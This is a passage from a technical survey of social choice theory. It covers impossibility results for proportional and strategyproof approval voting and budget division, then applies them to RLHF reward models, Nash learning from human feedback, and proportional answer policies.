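- **Weak efficiency.** If the voters between them approve at least k candidates, nobody without a single approval wins a seat.

No rule meets all three conditions if there are at least three seats, there are more candidates than seats, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats.

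The theorem's conditions are very weak. Proportionality is much weaker than JR, since it protects only separate groups that each support a single candidate. Strategyproofness allows voters to gain by adding candidates to their ballots, and it rules out only gains that any voter with the same approvals would welcome. The theorem also does not assume that the rule treats all voters or all candidates alike.

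Peters found the proof with a computer, starting from the smallest case of three voters, three seats and four candidates. A ballot can be any set of candidates except the empty set and the full set, so there are 14 ballots and 14³ = 2,744 profiles, each with four possible committees. Peters created a true-or-false variable for each pair of profile and committee, and wrote the axioms as a logical formula in these variables. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, showed that no such values exist. Peters then extracted a small set of contradictory requirements and simplified it into a proof that people can check.

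The proof repeats one step. Suppose one voter approves x and y, another approves only z, and a third approves only w. Proportionality requires that z and w get seats. Suppose x gets the third seat and y gets none.

1. The second voter adds x to their ballot. The rule must still elect x, z and w. If x or z lost, the second voter could get both by reporting only z again. Candidate w must win too. If the first two voters both approved x, y and z, proportionality would give w a seat, and strategyproofness prevents them from taking it away by shortening their ballots.
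2. The first voter drops x. Now y and w must win, because each has a voter who approves nobody else. If x took the last seat, the first voter would have gained y by dropping x. The seat therefore goes to z, and x gets none.

Seven such moves lead back to the original ballots:

| Move | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Candidate without a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b | c | d | b |
| 1 | b | a, c | d | a |
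| 2 | b | a | c, d | c |
| 3 | b | a, d | c | d |
| 4 | b | d | a, c | a |
| 5 | b | c, d | a | c |
| 6 | b | c | a, d | d |
| 7 | a, b | c | d | a |

The first and last rows have the same ballots but different committees, which is impossible for a rule that gives one result per profile. If a is the candidate without a seat at the start, swapping the names of a and b gives the same contradiction.

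Peters extended the result by showing that a rule for a larger election would also give a rule for this smallest case. To cover more voters, he copied each voter the same number of times, which is why the number of voters must be a multiple of the number of seats. To cover more candidates, he added ones whom nobody approves, since weak efficiency keeps them off the committee. For each extra seat, he added a voter and a candidate whom only that voter approves, and this candidate always takes the seat.

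In the smallest case, every committee omits one of the four candidates, so a voter either gets everyone they approve or misses exactly one. Because each voter has only two levels of satisfaction, majority preferences cannot cycle, even over whole committees.

Restricting the ballots may still help. Peters' solver found no impossibility in small elections where the candidates are ordered from left to right and every voter approves consecutive candidates. The proof above doesn't apply to such elections because it needs two-candidate ballots that pair a with each of b, c and d, and a can have at most two neighbours.

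### Other committee sizes and related theorems

The solver also found proportional and strategyproof rules for some small elections where the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats. Peters left open whether such rules exist for larger elections. The impossibility holds for all elections with at least three seats and at least k² voters if proportionality is strengthened to the Droop quota. The stronger condition requires a candidate c to win whenever more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only c, whatever the other ballots are.

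With two seats and an odd number of voters, AV is strategyproof and satisfies JR. It satisfies JR because any group of at least n/2 voters is a majority. If all its members approve the same candidate, the candidate with the most approvals also has a majority. Any two majorities share a voter, so at least one member of the group approves an elected candidate. With an even number of voters and at least four candidates, no weakly efficient rule can both guarantee a seat to every party with half the voters and prevent voters from gaining by any kind of false ballot.

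Conal Duddy found a related conflict for three candidates and two seats in *Electing a representative committee by approval ballot* (2014). As Peters restates the theorem, any rule that meets two conditions is open to manipulation. The first is that, for some number q, the rule does not elect y and z together when q voters approve only x and q + 1 approve y and z. The second, a Pareto condition, is that the rule does not elect x without y when everyone who approves x also approves y and someone approves y but not x.

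Duddy's theorem needs fewer candidates and seats than Peters' because its first condition protects a group of q voters out of 2q + 1. This is slightly less than half, so even EJR guarantees the group nothing. The theorem therefore does not contradict AV's success with two seats and an odd number of voters.

In party-approval elections, voters approve whole parties, and each party can win several seats. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves that no rule that treats all voters alike can be strategyproof and also give some representation to every sufficiently large group of voters with similar preferences. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2025) published a formal version of the proof. The conflict therefore remains even without the limit of one seat per candidate.

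### How much a free-rider must know

These theorems count a rule as manipulable if a false ballot helps in even one profile, but a voter who doesn't know the other ballots may not want to risk casting one. In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) calculated how many other ballots a voter must know to *safely* drop a candidate from their own, meaning that doing so can help the voter and cannot hurt them whatever the remaining ballots are.

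Under PAV with n voters and k seats, a voter who knows n/k ballots, rounded up, can sometimes drop a candidate from their own ballot safely, but a voter who knows at most ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 ballots never can. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, these thresholds are 100 and 89 ballots.

Sinay and Gonen conclude that anyone who reliably knows how about a tenth of the voters will vote could safely manipulate a ten-seat election. This seems too broad, because the known ballots must also guarantee a win for the candidate the manipulator leaves off their own ballot. A hundred known ballots would guarantee this if they all approved only that candidate, but might not if the voters' opinions varied.

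They also propose a family of rules that makes safe free-riding harder by giving up some proportionality. The j-th committee member whom a voter approves earns d/(j + d − 1) points, where d is at least 1. With d = 1 this is PAV. With d = 2 the points start at 1, 2/3, 1/2 and fall more slowly than under PAV, so each approved member already on the committee reduces the voter's influence less. As d grows, the rule approaches AV.

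| d | Voters a group needs for guaranteed representation | Known ballots that never make dropping safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | up to 89 |
| 2 | 200 | up to 152 |
| 3 | 300 | up to 199 |

The figures are again for 1,000 voters and ten seats. Doubling the size a group needs raises the second figure by only about 70 per cent, a poor trade-off for a small minority. The formula never protects against a voter who knows half the other ballots, however large d is.

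### Dividing a budget

Money can be split more finely than seats. A *distribution rule* divides a budget among the options on the basis of approval ballots, and a voter's utility is the share that goes to options they approve. The same mathematics applies to time, or to probability in a lottery. Three demands again conflict:

- **Efficiency.** No other division gives someone more and nobody less.
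- **Strategyproofness.** No false ballot increases the share that goes to options the voter really approves.
- **Positive share.** Every voter approves at least one option that receives something.

Positive share is a very weak form of fairness, but it matters when people pay into the budget themselves. Few donors would join a common fund that might give nothing to the charities they support.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, conjectured that no rule can meet all three demands. The version they published in 2005 proved a weaker result for at least five voters and 17 options, assuming that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike and guarantees each of the n voters a utility of at least 1/n. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, proved the full conjecture for at least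 six voters and four options, without assuming equal treatment.

They too used a SAT solver. This was possible because efficiency and positive share depend only on which options receive money, not how much, so there are finitely many cases to check. The proof uses 386 profiles. In a later presentation with the same title, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) showed that five voters and two profiles are enough if the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike.

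Suppose the five voters approve {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}. Swapping b and c leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so b and c must receive equal shares. Those shares are above zero, since otherwise the fourth voter would get nothing. The fifth voter does not approve c, so that voter gets less than the whole budget.

Now suppose the fifth voter reports {b, d} instead. Swapping c and d produces the same ballots, so the two must receive equal shares. If those shares were above zero, moving c's money to a and d's money to b would give the first voter more and nobody less. By efficiency, then, c and d receive nothing, and the whole budget goes to a and b. The fifth voter really approves both of these options, and so gains by lying.

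In both profiles, *a* has the most approvals and beats every other option in a majority vote. Majority preferences might still cycle over ways of dividing the money, but none of the three demands refers to majorities.

The proof requires at least five voters and four options. In *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, Duddy (2015) showed that with at most four voters or at most three options, a rule can satisfy efficiency, strategyproofness, equal treatment and even *proportional sharing*. This stronger condition gives any group a fair chance that at least one member likes the outcome.

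### Which two demands each rule keeps

Three well-known rules each meet a different pair of the demands. The *utilitarian rule* gives the whole budget to the option with the most approvals, or divides it equally if several tie. The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each voter an equal part of the budget and spends it on whichever of that voter's approved options has the most approvals overall, again dividing it equally in a tie. The *Nash product rule* chooses the division that makes the product of all voters' utilities as large as possible. For the two profiles in the proof, the results are:

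| Rule | Fifth voter reports a, b | Fifth voter reports b, d | Demand it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | a 100% | a 100% | Positive share |
| Conditional utilitarian | a 80%, b 10%, c 10% | a 60%, b 20%, c 10%, d 10% | Efficiency |
| Nash product | a 74%, b 13%, c 13% | a 60%, b 40% | Strategyproofness |

The utilitarian rule leaves the fourth voter, who approves b and c, with nothing. It is strategyproof for the same reason as AV.

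The conditional utilitarian rule gives every voter a share. If the fifth voter really approves a and b, lying reduces that voter's utility from 90 to 80 per cent, because it takes money from a. But the division in the second profile is wasteful, because moving c's 10 per cent to a and d's 10 per cent to b would help the first voter and harm nobody. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) describe the rule as a variant of random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn voter decides. They found that it wastes little when there are few voters.

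Under the Nash product rule, the fifth voter's lie raises their utility from 87 to 100 per cent. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so a small increase in a voter's utility u has weight 1/u. Voters who seem to get little therefore have more influence over how the next bit of money is spent. At the honest division, the fifth voter's weight is 1/0.87, or about 1.15. After the lie, the voter seems to get only 40 per cent, so the weight rises to 2.5. PAV is vulnerable for much the same reason, since each voter's total points also grow roughly like a logarithm.

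These weights also make the Nash product rule fair. In the division that maximizes the product, the weights of an option's approvers must add up to the same number for every funded option, since otherwise moving money between options would increase the product. With n voters, this number is n. One can therefore divide the budget into n equal parts and spend each voter's part only on options that voter approves, so the options approved by at least one member of a group receive at least the group's proportional share. This condition is called *group fair share*.

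In the 60/40 profile, if everyone approves only their first choice, the Nash product and conditional utilitarian rules both divide the budget 60 to 40 between a and b, while the utilitarian rule gives it all to a. If everyone approves their top two, all three rules give the whole budget to b.

### What a false ballot can gain

The impossibility result does not measure how much a voter can gain by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) measures this gain with the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a false ballot can multiply a voter's utility. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1, and the paper proves that the Nash product rule has a ratio of 2. Even when a group of voters coordinates its ballots under the Nash product rule, at least one member cannot more than double their utility.

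Other efficient rules can have much worse incentive ratios. The *egalitarian rule* first maximizes the worst-off voter's utility, then the second worst-off voter's, and so on. Its incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of options. For the *fair utilitarian rule*, which also satisfies group fair share, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters.

The Nash product rule satisfies *average fair share*, which requires that if all members of a group approve a common option, their average utility be at least the group's share of the voters. No rule that satisfies this condition has a ratio below 2, so achieving a lower ratio would mean giving it up.

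One example has 20 voters. Nine approve only x, eight approve y₁, y₂ and y₃, and three approve x and a different one of the y options each. Average fair share requires at least 40 per cent of the budget to go to the y options. If y₁ receives no more than y₂ or y₃, those two together receive at least 26.7 per cent, so the voter who approves x and y₁ sees at most 73.3 per cent go to those options. If this voter leaves x off the ballot, average fair share requires 55 per cent for x and 45 per cent for y₁, so the whole budget goes to options the voter approves. In larger versions of the example, the share that goes to the voter's approved options under honest reporting falls towards a half.

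Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with several kinds of approval profiles. Under the Nash product rule, someone could gain by lying in almost every profile, but never by much. The egalitarian rule was also manipulable in almost every profile, with larger gains. Under the fair utilitarian rule, the average gain was far smaller than the worst case suggests. Small gains may not be worth the effort of finding a profitable lie, but the simulations measured only the most a voter could gain from a false ballot, not how often real voters would look for one.

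## One reward model for people who disagree in a cycle

The usual way to fit a reward model to people's comparisons uses a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items compared in pairs. It suits people who agree on what a good answer is but sometimes misjudge it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that people also judge AI answers differently because their values differ. When they do, fitting the reward model works as a voting rule.

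### Fitting a number to each answer

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each answer x a reward r(x) and predicts that the share of people who prefer x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

If p is this share, the *log-odds* of x over y are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Under the model, they equal r(x) − r(y). People therefore split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, and a reward lead of log 2, about 0.69, gives odds of two to one. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

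In the three-way cycle every majority is two thirds, so a perfect fit would need

r(a) − r(b) = r(b) − r(c) = r(c) − r(a) = log 2.

The three differences always add up to zero, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

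RLHF next trains the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from where it started. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If all rewards are equal, the probabilities don't change, so the comparisons have no effect and the model keeps whatever leaning it started with.

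### The Borda order

Even when majorities do not form a cycle, the fitted reward model can still rank two answers against the majority. Fitting minimises a loss that is higher when the model gives lower probabilities to the choices people made. Suppose developers collect the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers. If r(x) rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum, over every other answer y, of the predicted share of people who prefer x to y minus the observed share. At the best fit this sum is zero, so each answer's predicted shares have the same total as its observed shares.

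The observed total is the answer's Borda score divided by the number of people. The predicted total rises with the reward, because if x has a higher reward than z, the model predicts that x beats z and that x does better than z against every third answer. The rewards therefore rank the answers by Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and illustrates it with five people choosing a colour, an example that is the 60/40 profile with the answers renamed.

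In that profile the best fit sets r(c) to 0, r(a) to 1.24 and r(b) to 1.55:

| | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The totals match, at 1.2 for a and 1.4 for b, but the reward model predicts that most people prefer b to a, although 60 out of 100 prefer a. If the language model starts out giving all three answers equally often and τ is 1, then after training it gives b 51 per cent of the time and a 38 per cent. It gives c the other 11 per cent, even though everyone prefers b to c. If τ is 0.1, it gives b about 95 per cent of the time.

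This is good for the 40 people who rank a last, since b is also the only option in the proportional veto core. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like fitting may explain why some models feel like "the safe average", because it favours answers that many people find acceptable. But the protection is accidental, as it was in elections, and it depends on how developers choose the pairs. If they compare a with b more than twice as often as the other pairs, a gets a higher reward than b.

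The choice of answers also matters. Suppose the list also contains a near-copy of answer a, which everybody ranks just below a. The Borda score of a rises to 220 and that of b to 180, so a now wins. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the winner can depend on what the model happened to write. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang found a way to weight the comparisons that makes the fit robust to such copies.

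### One label per comparison

RLHF can miss the majority's favourite even in a profile this simple. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute its success in practice to developers usually collecting only one label per comparison. The observed share on each pair is then 0 or 1, so an answer's total is the number of other answers it beat. An answer that won all its comparisons has the highest total and so gets the highest reward. The researchers prove that, under this assumption, RLHF always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one.

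The theorem is correct, but it concerns the Condorcet winner in the collected labels, which may differ from the population's. Suppose developers label each pair in the 60/40 profile by asking one person, drawn at random and independently for each pair. The labels then make b the winner 40 per cent of the time and a only 36 per cent, and they form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent, although the population has none. So one label per comparison is not enough for RLHF to reliably choose the option that most people prefer.

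Some developers also collect labels differently, by having each labeler rank several answers. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of showing each labeler between four and nine. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, that person's favourite wins every comparison. Fitting the reward model to that prompt then amounts to a random dictatorship, which picks a with probability 60 per cent and b with probability 40 per cent. This is proportional, but only if the prompt is treated in isolation.

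In practice, a reward model is a neural network that gives similar scores to similar prompts and answers, so one person's label on a question about abortion affects the scores for other questions about abortion. The model therefore pools labels from different people again, the observed shares become fractions, and the argument for the Borda order applies. This makes the one-label theorem most convincing for prompts that have little in common with any others.

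When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. If the reward model can give each answer any score, this rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, the majority criterion and Condorcet consistency. In the 60/40 profile it chooses a, so the 40 people lose the protection they had under Borda scoring. The rule also treats a majority of 51 to 49 exactly like a unanimous vote.

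### When any reward can follow the majorities

Cycles are a problem for any way of assigning rewards, not only the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that x have a higher reward than y whenever a majority prefers x to y. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

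Rewards are numbers, so they cannot rank options in a cycle. Conversely, majority preferences without ties or cycles form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking match them. In the 60/40 profile, rewards of 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c are enough. The Bradley-Terry fit chooses b because of its fitting method, even though rewards that follow the majority exist. In the three-way cycle, no fitting method can find such rewards. Developers can avoid this problem only by giving up the single reward, for example by keeping several rewards or modelling the pairs directly.

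We can detect cycles by checking only sets of three answers. If a longer cycle runs from y₁ to y₂ to y₃ and onwards, a majority prefers either y₃ to y₁ or y₁ to y₃. In the first case, the three answers form a cycle. In the second, we can drop y₂ and get a shorter cycle.

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. In their *Luce model*, each answer has a positive weight. Each person builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights of the answers that remain. The number of labelers stays fixed at three or more, and the weights stay within fixed limits. The probability of at least one cycle among n answers is then at least

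1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. Equal weights give the case in which every ranking is equally likely, but the result does not need them.

However, these cycles come from the small number of labelers. If x and y have weights u and v, a random person in the Luce model prefers x to y with probability u/(u + v). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so a reward model fits the population perfectly. For a fixed list of answers with different weights, cycles disappear as the number of labelers grows. The theorem shows that a small panel's collective preferences will contain a cycle somewhere in a long enough list. It does not show whether whole populations have cyclic preferences, because the Luce model assumes that they do not.

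Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few answers and that developers stop training before the language model settles on a single answer. Their theorems describe the limit of many answers and full optimisation, so the problem is less severe in ordinary training than the theorems imply.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because this model doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent a cycle. Two language models then play a game in which each is trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The game reaches equilibrium when neither model can improve its chances of being preferred by changing how often it gives each answer.

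This equilibrium is a maximal lottery, the unbeaten random choice that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. A model that always gave *a* would lose to one that always gave *c*, and any other fixed answer would also lose to one of the others.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning gives a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three. A cycle among some answers does not guarantee mixing, because an answer outside the cycle may beat every answer in it. Under the Luce model, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows, roughly as 1/√n with three labelers and almost as fast as 1/n with many. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. On that view, a cycle, which no reward model can represent,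 would keep minority answers in use.

A maximal lottery can mix several answers without giving each group its share. Suppose the three groups in the cycle have unequal sizes, with 40 people ranking a-b-c, 35 ranking b-c-a and 25 ranking c-a-b. Majorities prefer a to b (65 to 35), b to c (75 to 25) and c to a (60 to 40). In a cycle of three, each answer's probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The lottery therefore picks a with probability 50%, b with 20% and c with 30%, although the groups that rank them first make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the people.

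| | 60/40 profile | Three-way cycle | Unequal cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | a 60%, b 40% | 33% each | a 40%, b 35%, c 25% |
| Highest Bradley-Terry reward | b | tie | b |
| Highest reward with majority labels | a | tie | tie |
| Nash learning | always a | 33% each | a 50%, b 20%, c 30% |

In the unequal cycle, Nash learning gives c, the smallest group's favourite, more often than b, which the group of 35 prefers. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks b highest, with a Borda score of 110 against 105 for a and 85 for c. Fully optimising that fit would always produce b, the answer that Nash learning gives least often.

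The mixture can also exclude a minority's first choice. Suppose three people rank four answers z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-w-x-z. They split two to one on every pair, in the pattern that Liu and colleagues use to show that Nash learning can leave out part of a cycle. The maximal lottery picks w, x and y a third of the time each and never picks z, even though z is one person's first choice and w is nobody's.

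Mixing never protects a minority from a united majority. If more than half the people rank the same answer first, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the 60/40 profile, the 40 therefore get their last choice every time, and they would do better under the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If developers want each group to have its share of the answers, they need a policy designed to be proportional.

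### How often real preferences form cycles

The argument that Nash learning protects minorities depends on cycles being common, and there is little evidence that they are. In a simulation that drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, Liu and colleagues found cycles about 6 per cent of the time, close to the figure of just under 9 per cent for equally likely rankings. Both figures describe invented populations. For real ones, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Kurrild-Klitgaard that documents a cycle in a large electorate, which proves that cycles occur but doesn't show how often.

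Developers cannot easily tell from their existing comparison data how often majority preferences form a cycle. If people are evenly split on every pair among three answers, and each pair gets one independent label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. The 60/40 profile produces cycles almost as often. Counting the cycles in such data would therefore greatly overstate how often majority preferences are cyclic. A proper count would require many people to judge the same three pairs, on many prompts, but cost already leads developers to buy only one label per pair.

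### Richer representations

Whether a cycle causes trouble also depends on which answers the reward model can tell apart. A neural network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the *embedding*, and a final layer turns the embedding into a reward. Two answers with the same embedding therefore get the same reward. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study what happens as the embedding becomes more detailed.

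They measure a reward model by its *excess loss*, which is how much worse it predicts people's choices than a model that knew the true share on every pair. For answers x and y, let

- p be the true share of people who prefer x to y,
- q be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one, and
- s be the share that the reward model predicts.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖s) measures the cost of predicting s when the truth is p. Averaged over all pairs, the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

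average KL(p‖s) = average KL(p‖q) + average KL(q‖s).

The first part, the *embedding loss*, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the *agreement cost*, arises because no single set of rewards matches what remains. The split is exact because log(p/s) = log(p/q) + log(q/s), and because q and s are constant within each group of indistinguishable pairs. Averaging over a group therefore replaces p with q in the second part.

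In the three-way cycle, for example, the embedding loss is zero if the embedding distinguishes all three answers. The best rewards are then equal, and the agreement cost is about 0.057 per pair. If the embedding merges a and c, people appear evenly split between the merged answer and b, because two thirds prefer a to b but only one third prefer c to b. Equal rewards match this split exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057.

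To bound the agreement cost from below, Dong, Yu and Poupart add up the log-odds around any three answers. Call the sum C. Rewards can match the shares only if C is zero, and the agreement cost is at least

1/18 × the average of κC²,

where κ is the smallest value of q(1 − q) among the three pairs. In the three-way cycle C is 3 log 2, and the bound comes to a little under a third of the true cost. A more detailed embedding brings q closer to p, so cycles that averaging had hidden reappear and push the bound up.

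The bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than q on any pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart call this condition mild, but the best fit to the 60/40 profile violates it by predicting that 78 per cent prefer a to c when the true share is 60 per cent.

They tested the theory on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (their rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (their judgments of chatbot replies). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and used ready-made sentence encoders for the embeddings. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

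That conclusion is too strong if it concerns the best reward that an embedding allows. When a finer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, as their theory assumes, a reward model can still assign the same rewards as before, so the lowest possible total cannot rise. In the three-way cycle, it is 0.057 whether or not the embedding merges a and c. If the total rises in an experiment, either the fitting fell short, for example because gradient descent stopped before reaching the best rewards, or the finer embedding lost information that the coarser one had.

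A rising agreement cost also does not show that cycles are common. The 60/40 profile has no cycle, but its agreement cost is about 0.11 per pair, twice that of the three-way cycle, because the Bradley-Terry formula cannot match its percentages. The experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies measure both kinds of misfit together. They do show that a coarse reward model can look free of conflict because it cannot distinguish the answers people disagree about. The excess loss splits the same way for *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

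### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

So far the fitted rewards have at least agreed with unanimous preferences, since an answer that everybody prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. Even this can fail when the reward model cannot set each answer's reward independently. Ge and colleagues study *linear* rewards, where each answer has a list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They assume each person's ranking also comes from such a sum, with that person's own weights.

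Under this restriction, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank x below y even when everybody prefers x to y. It can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some linear reward produces that ranking. Earlier examples of the second failure relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, but both failures can occur when every pair is compared equally often.

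A simplified version of their example has three answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group has weights (1, 1) and ranks them in this order, while a smaller group has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them in reverse. The best fit spaces the rewards evenly in the larger group's order, so its weights must be (t, 0) for some positive t, which ignore the second feature. Now suppose every answer gets a near-copy, and the copy of the last one is a tiny distance from (0, 0) in the direction (−1, 2). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the fitted weights hardly change, so the copy gets a lower reward than the original.

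Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model to majority labels finds a ranking that agrees with every majority, if a linear reward can produce one. But when rewards must be linear, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimous preferences. The Copeland repair that Xiao and colleagues propose therefore no longer guarantees Pareto efficiency with linear rewards.

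Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both demands. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. The rule also satisfies the majority criterion, so in the 60/40 profile it would choose a. Respecting unanimous preferences doesn't help the 40 there, because everyone agrees that b is better than c and the disagreement is about a.

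Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual fitting method and asked whether a more flexible reward model or better data would restore Pareto efficiency. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A large group of human raters seldom agrees unanimously, but one answer can easily be both more helpful and less harmful than another, and it would be strange if the better answer got a lower reward. Their examples show that it still can when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters.

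Better data does help in an idealised case. A linear reward model compares two answers by the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody compared. With such data, fitted weights of a given length suit a voter better the closer their direction is to that of the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights went against a change that every voter likes, turning them towards that change would bring them closer to every voter's weights and reduce the loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

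Pareto efficiency can fail again if the lengths vary with direction, although developers can fix this by rescaling the differences. Majority consistency fails even with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If votes are split between two principles, following the majority means obeying the first completely when it gets 51 per cent of the votes and ignoring it when it gets 49 per cent. A compromise between the two may be better.

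Real comparisons do not cover all directions evenly, because they come from whatever answers a language model produces. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in underrepresented directions, or collecting more of them, but they have not yet worked out how many comparisons this would take.

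## Answer probabilities in proportion to groups of opinion

A language model answers similar questions many times, so unlike an election with a single winner, it can divide its answers between groups. In the 60/40 profile, it could give answer *a* 60 per cent of the time and answer *b* the rest. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a training method with this aim that needs only pairwise comparisons, the kind of data developers already collect.

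### A floor and a cap for each group

Kim and colleagues put everyone who shares a first choice into one group and ignore the rest of their rankings. A *policy* gives each answer a probability. Their two axioms limit how far the probability of a group's favourite may depart from the group's size:

- **α-population-proportional alignment (α-PPA).** The probability of each answer is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. Here α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it may vary from profile to profile.
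- **γ-population-bounded manipulability (γ-PBM).** Whatever rankings a group's members report, the probability of their true favourite is at most γ₁ times the group's share of the population, plus γ₂. Here γ₁ is greater than 0, and γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1.

In its weakest form, α-PPA requires that every answer somebody ranks first has some chance of being chosen. If α is 1, the probabilities must match the shares exactly, since both add up to 1. Under γ-PBM, setting γ₁ to 1 and γ₂ to 0 makes the cap equal to the group's own share. If both are one half, a group with 40 per cent of the people can give its favourite a probability of at most 70 per cent. Whatever the values, a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes everybody. The cap applies to honest reports as well as false ones.

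Suppose 501 people prefer x to y and 499 prefer y to x. Nash learning always gives x, and so does RLHF if the language model fully maximises its reward. This violates α-PPA because the model never gives the answer that 499 people prefer, and γ-PBM because 501 people are enough to make x certain. If two of those 501 switch to preferring y, the model always gives y instead.

RLHF fails here only because it optimises the reward fully. Suppose the language model starts out giving two answers equally often, and let τ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from that start. When τ is 1, RLHF reproduces the split in opinion exactly. When τ is 0.1, a 60/40 split leads it to give the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time.

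Groups can also gain a lot by lying. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30 people rank x-y-z, 45 rank y-x-z and 25 rank z-x-y. Fully optimised RLHF picks x, which has the highest Borda score (130, against 120 for y). If the 45 report y-z-x instead, x falls to 85 while y stays at 120, so y wins every time.

Under Nash learning, a group can gain by creating a majority cycle. Suppose 34.3 per cent of people like x best, 32.3 per cent like y best and 33.3 per cent like z best, and each group splits evenly over the other two answers. Then x narrowly beats both rivals, so Nash learning always gives x. If all of z's supporters report that they prefer y to x, the reported majorities prefer y to x, x to z and z to y. In such a cycle, a large margin between two answers favours the third. Only the margin between x and y is large, so Nash learning gives z about 94 per cent of the time.

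No rule can satisfy both α-PPA and Condorcet consistency, as the 60/40 profile shows. Option a is the Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency gives it probability 1. Option b then gets probability 0, but α-PPA requires at least 0.4α because 40 per cent of people rank b first. The proof does not depend on a cycle or on option c, so the conflict arises even with two options, where Arrow's theorem does not rule out majority rule. Condorcet consistency also violates γ-PBM here, because it gives probability 1 to an option that 60 per cent rank first.

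### Random dictatorship

*Random dictatorship* draws one person at random and selects that person's first choice. Each answer's probability equals its share of first choices, so the rule meets both axioms in their strongest form. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and the owner then gets the answer ranked first on it.

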